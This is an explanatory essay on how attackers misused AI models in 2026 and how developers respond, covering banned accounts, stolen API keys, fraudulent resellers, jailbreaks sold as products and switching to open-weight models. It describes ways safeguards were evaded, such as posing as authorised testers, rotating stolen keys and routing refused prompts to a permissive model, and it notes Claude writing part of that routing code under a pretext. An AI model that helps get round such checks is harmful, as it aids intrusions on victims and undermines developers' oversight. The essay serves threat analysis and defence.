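Developers usually ban accounts they catch misusing a model. The user can't argue with a ban as they can with a refusal, and the developer keeps a record of what they did. Anthropic has used such records to study attackers as a group.

### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues began with accounts that Anthropic's automated checks and investigators had caught. They summarised what each account holder had done and matched it to MITRE's catalogue, which gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They left out less well-documented accounts and do not say how many.

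They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and how much harm resulted or could have. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would then score zero, although a developer would want to catch that person early. Because the researchers add the factors, a high score does not mean that an attack succeeded.

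According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of 832 accounts (67.3%) used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. The least skilled people used it for about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled for about 20, so it is hard to judge someone's ability from the range of their requests.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Most of the increase probably came from accounts rated medium risk. Verizon's annual data breach report used an eleven-month version of the same data, covering 793 accounts. Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, notes that fewer than 1% of those accounts were rated high or critical.

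Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The ratio of riskier accounts to low-risk ones went from about 0.50 to 1.28. If attackers' behaviour had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. Detection alone probably does not explain a change that large, but it could explain a good deal of it. Anthropic began building a classifier to detect intrusions carried out with Claude Code around the middle of the study period, after the extortion case.

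The researchers also report that requests for help finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits their view that attackers are using AI later in their intrusions, but the figures come from the same sample of caught accounts.

That sample cannot show how many attackers Anthropic missed or whether they worked differently from those it caught. For example, someone who spread a job over unconnected accounts was less likely to appear in it. The sample is also made up of accounts, and one person can hold several.

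The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that skilled attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using other companies' models or open ones. If so, Anthropic's study understates what the most capable attackers do. Axios reported that the hackers in Cisco Talos's logs mostly used closed models, which suggests that many still accept the monitoring. But those logs came from machines running tools such as Claude Code and Codex, so they would tend to show closed models.

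### Returning after a ban

The study does not follow people after their bans, but Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several who came back. In May, the company banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biology researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on new subscriptions under new identities.

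Anthropic also closed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, which it accuses of copying Claude's abilities. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts.

An intruder can replace a banned account in the same ways, although neither case was a computer intrusion. The attacks that followed the Mexican breach also continued after two companies had banned the attacker.

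Anthropic tries to make it harder for banned users to return by tracing groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, so it can act against them all together. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity. Neither measure works as well against someone using an honest customer's account.

### A month on stolen keys

An API key is a secret string that lets software use a model on the key owner's account. Companies sometimes expose their keys by accident, for instance in public code or in apps that anyone can download.

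In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into systems for a political cause) whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The campaign targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, as well as companies that supplied them with software. The hacktivist collected exposed keys and alternated between them, so that the requests to Claude blended in with those of the keys' owners.

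The hacktivist kept track of 42 targets and gained internal access to at least 14. Claude helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, that worked on at least four sites. Anthropic estimates that the hacktivist took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, student applications (some from minors), and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from one platform for managing political campaigns.

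The hacktivist then combined this material with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks and built a search engine for it. Anyone visiting the resulting dark web sites could search by name for people connected to the targeted political movement.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) repeats Anthropic's view that a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That may be true, but Anthropic does not say how skilled this person was. Someone who could manage a group of AI agents and build a program to switch between stolen keys was probably not a beginner.

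The stolen keys made the hacktivist much harder to ban. Requests made with a stolen key appear in the developer's records under the key's owner, so banning the account would cut off an innocent customer. Cancelling one key would stop the hacktivist only until the program switched to another. The keys also make it harder to monitor activity across sessions, because one person's campaign can look like a few odd requests from each of several honest companies.

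A stolen key does not bypass refusal training, because the model receives the same text whoever owns the key. The hacktivist still had to get Claude to help. Anthropic does not report what pretext the hacktivist used, if any, or how often Claude refused.

The owner of a stolen key might notice the theft because of an unexpected bill or a sudden increase in use. Anthropic does not say whether any of the owners did, or how it discovered the campaign.

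### Victims' keys and fake resellers

Extortionists also steal AI keys from the companies they break into. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, found AI keys in several victims' systems and switched to using them for their own work. They used one key to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. This hid who was responsible and presumably left the key's owner with the bill.

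A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 targeted hotel booking and financial platforms before moving on to AI companies, and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. The attacker tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's keys for several companies' models, then used those keys to continue attacking the vendor and others.

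GTG-50020 went on to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all of them failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys in these cases came from its customers and that the attackers did not break into Anthropic's own systems.

Other criminals buy keys instead of stealing them. Brokers supply stolen keys to fraudulent resellers, who sell cheap access to models and replace each key when it stops working. Some resellers also cheat their customers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

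Jailbreaks are also for sale. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that one forum user turned a set of jailbreaks into a commercial product within three months. The security company ThreatDown (2026) found that most "criminal AI" on sale is a jailbroken mainstream model, resold access to one, or a scam. Models that criminals have trained themselves are extremely rare.

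Much of this market therefore depends on the companies whose safeguards it gets around. If a developer blocks a jailbreak or cancels a key, a product that relies on it may stop working for all its customers until the seller finds a replacement.

### Taking the request to another model

A user refused by one model can send the same request to another, as the Mexican attacker did by using both Claude and ChatGPT. The biology platform's operator automated the switch with a system that used a competitor's more permissive model for prompts Claude would probably refuse. Before each release, a test checked that none of those prompts reached Claude. Claude itself wrote much of the code, because the operator had described the work as a way to reduce refusals of legitimate requests.

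Intruders also combine models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article on research by the security company CrowdStrike. Between May and August 2026, four groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All four got past the models' safeguards, often by presenting their work as authorised testing. Their victims included healthcare organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. It is unclear from the summary whether the groups turned to DeepSeek because Claude had refused them.

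A person who switches services may still be using the same model. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Someone who left Claude for one of these services could have been using Claude again without knowing it.

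### Models with no account to ban

DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning the company publishes the numbers that make up each model and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. People who run one themselves have no account for a developer to ban, and no company sees their requests. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing, or download a copy someone else has retrained.

Alger (2026) reports that ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, with labels such as "uncensored". People downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. These figures show that such models are easy to find, but they don't measure how many people use them for intrusions, because one person can download many models and people want unrestricted ones for many other reasons.

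Until recently, the best open models were much weaker at hacking than the best closed ones. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, has reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 about five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public.

The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from people who opened it in Firefox. Lambert points out that finding such a flaw is only one step in an attack, and the attacker still has to get people to visit the page. He had earlier argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by that view but was nervous about it.

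Refusals by one company's model may also have affected how Zhipu developed GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers tried to collect Claude Fable's answers to security problems to train their own model. Fable's safeguards made this so difficult that they switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

Anthropic does not say how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from this work. If the answers made a large difference, Fable's safeguards protected Fable but did not stop those answers from improving a model that anyone can now download. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CyberScoop reported that three American government agencies had also accused Chinese AI companies that week of a "systematic" effort to copy American models illegally.

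### The value of one company's refusals

How much a refusal helps depends on what else the attacker can use. It does little more than briefly delay an attacker who can switch to an equally good model that will do the job, but it can keep them from finishing if the alternatives are much weaker.

Attackers had alternatives to AI for most of the work in Anthropic's study. Munera reports that Verizon compared the techniques people asked about with those in known malware. The median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique found in one such program or none. Refusing these requests mainly delays attackers, because they can find the knowledge elsewhere.

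Switching models still takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons attackers use AI. An attacker may have to open an account, find a way to pay and explain the job again. Good notes make this faster, and software like the biology platform's makes these steps almost unnecessary. The published cases don't include measurements of how much time intruders lost by switching.

There is better evidence that safeguards can push people towards weaker models. In a separate biology case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk research on its stronger models, and a researcher ended up using only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment is plausible because both models were much less capable than its newest ones.

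CrowdStrike's findings also suggest that the choice of model matters to attackers. All four groups could have relied on DeepSeek's free models, but they mostly used Claude, even though they had to get past its safeguards. They may have been used to Claude, and they probably also found it better for the work.

Each new commercial account gives another company a chance to notice the attacker, especially if the first company has warned the new one. Anthropic, for example, shared its findings on the biology platform with other affected AI developers.

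However, refusals may drive attackers to run models on their own computers, where no AI company can see what they are doing. If MuddyWater had used a local model instead of Gemini, it would not have shown Google the details that helped disrupt its campaign.

A developer can reduce this problem by investigating suspicious requests as well as refusing them, so that it learns something before the attacker leaves. Attackers who run their own models can also make mistakes. CrowdStrike could study all four groups because they had left their AI systems open to anyone on the internet.
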